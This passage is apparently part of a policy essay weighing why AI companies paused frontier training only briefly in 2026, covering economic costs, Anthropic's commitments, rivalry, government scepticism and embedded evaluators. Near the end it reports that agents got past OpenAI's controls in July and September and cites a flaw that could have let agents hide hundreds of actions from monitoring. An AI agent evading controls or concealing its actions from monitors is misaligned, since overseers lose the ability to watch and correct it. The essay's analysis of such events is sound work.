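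The cost of ending the boom is also rising. If the excess spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, its effect in Furman's model would reach about 0.7% of GDP by the end of 2028, before counting share prices. It is 0.3% today, so that is an increase of roughly 45% a year. This rise is consistent with the timing claim but slower than the yearly doubling in the earlier four-year example, so an estimate of danger that doubled every year would catch up sooner.

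A pause in training would probably cost less than Furman's bust, at least at first, because data centres also run the models already on sale. The cost would also depend on the design of the rule. Amodei once considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas ability thresholds would not.

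### What slowing costs one company

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over future years, but the company can meet them only if its revenue grows several times over, and its growth has been coming from better models.

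Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company would lose to its rivals if it stopped using AI to build better AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down would hurt them competitively. Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay therefore equals about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, and perhaps half of a lead over an American rival.

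If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, losing six weeks of work also means losing about as much progress as twelve weeks would have produced then. As research speeds up, a pause of any given length delays more progress, even if no new customers depend on the result.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have caused the rise, and investors may have been reassured that Amodei rejected a longer halt. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down for safety. They might have reacted differently to a delay of a year.

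### Why so little stopped

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are too great to give up, and he believes developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. People who think the danger is exaggerated have a simpler explanation for why development continues.

Cost to society as a whole seems to explain least. Furman's estimate is modest, and Trump didn't cite the economy in the remarks that Condon reports. He said other people wanted to stop American progress because the US was leading China. Cost to the companies is a better explanation, particularly of why they paused unreleased models and left the profitable ones alone. But a cautious company would do the same if it thought the danger lay mainly in the next models, so this pattern isn't enough to distinguish the two motives.

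Doubt about the danger explains much of what the government did. Trump believes the fears are overblown, and the small damage in July made that view easy to hold. His opinion matters especially because the federal government could make all the American companies slow down together. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's support.

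Doubt is a poor explanation of what the companies did, unless their leaders did not mean what they wrote. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei is sincere, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf says Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. He also objects that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any of them if they became inconvenient. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it, but nobody has to admit the evaluators. Karpf thinks these evaluators, earning perhaps a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, would be overmatched or would end up applying for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

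The November essay answers part of this criticism. Amodei now asks for mandatory testing, for an agency that could block even an internal training run, and for companies to remain liable in court. Such an agency could also stop Anthropic, so the proposal is hard to describe as self-regulation. But a rule that ties training to safeguards would suit Anthropic, which already spends heavily on them. The timing also fits Karpf's criticism, since Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November and announced the delay eleven days later. However, waiting until after the sale meant that shareholders could punish the decision immediately, so the timing doesn't prove much about motive.

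Rivalry has the best direct evidence. Both companies say that slowing down alone would hurt them, both have asked others to join them, and their pauses have been short. If rivalry were the whole explanation, though, both should welcome a rule that bound everyone. Anthropic has asked for one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on the same day as Amodei's sequel, proposes shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But it also says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative, and Parekh observes that it names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

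OpenAI acted more like a company confident in its safeguards. It found a weakness, fixed it, looked for more and carried on, which is a reasonable way to run an airline or a chemical plant. But agents had already got past its controls in July, and did so again in September. In October, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected the safeguards it relies on, but Reuters reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

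### How much one year can settle

Events in 2026 counted against the prediction that companies will never give up anything for safety until a disaster forces them to. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed work on their most advanced models, and no incident of its own prompted Anthropic's decision. Events that autumn also counted against Callander's prediction that a growing industry will capture politics. Parekh reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and are preparing AI legislation, while candidates who wanted tougher rules for data centres won governorships from Texas to Ohio. However, voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than rogue agents, and any AI legislation would still need the president's signature.

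The stronger prediction, that people will be unable to switch off dangerous systems because they depend on them, went untested. Nobody tried to withdraw a generation of models, so it is not known what customers would have tolerated. The small response does not prove that stopping had become too expensive, because the July attack did little damage. A few weeks' delay and some repairs may have been about right if the chance of something much worse was low, but they were far too little if it was high, and it is not possible to tell which from the events of the year.

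One year also can't cleanly separate the explanations, because rivalry, doubt and confidence in safeguards all predict short pauses. Anthropic's decision in January may help. If the company judges its safeguards inadequate and extends the delay while its rivals keep training, competition will look less decisive than it does now. If it starts on time, outsiders will need the embedded evaluators' view of the safeguards to tell whether the company had finished the work or had only used up its lead over rivals.
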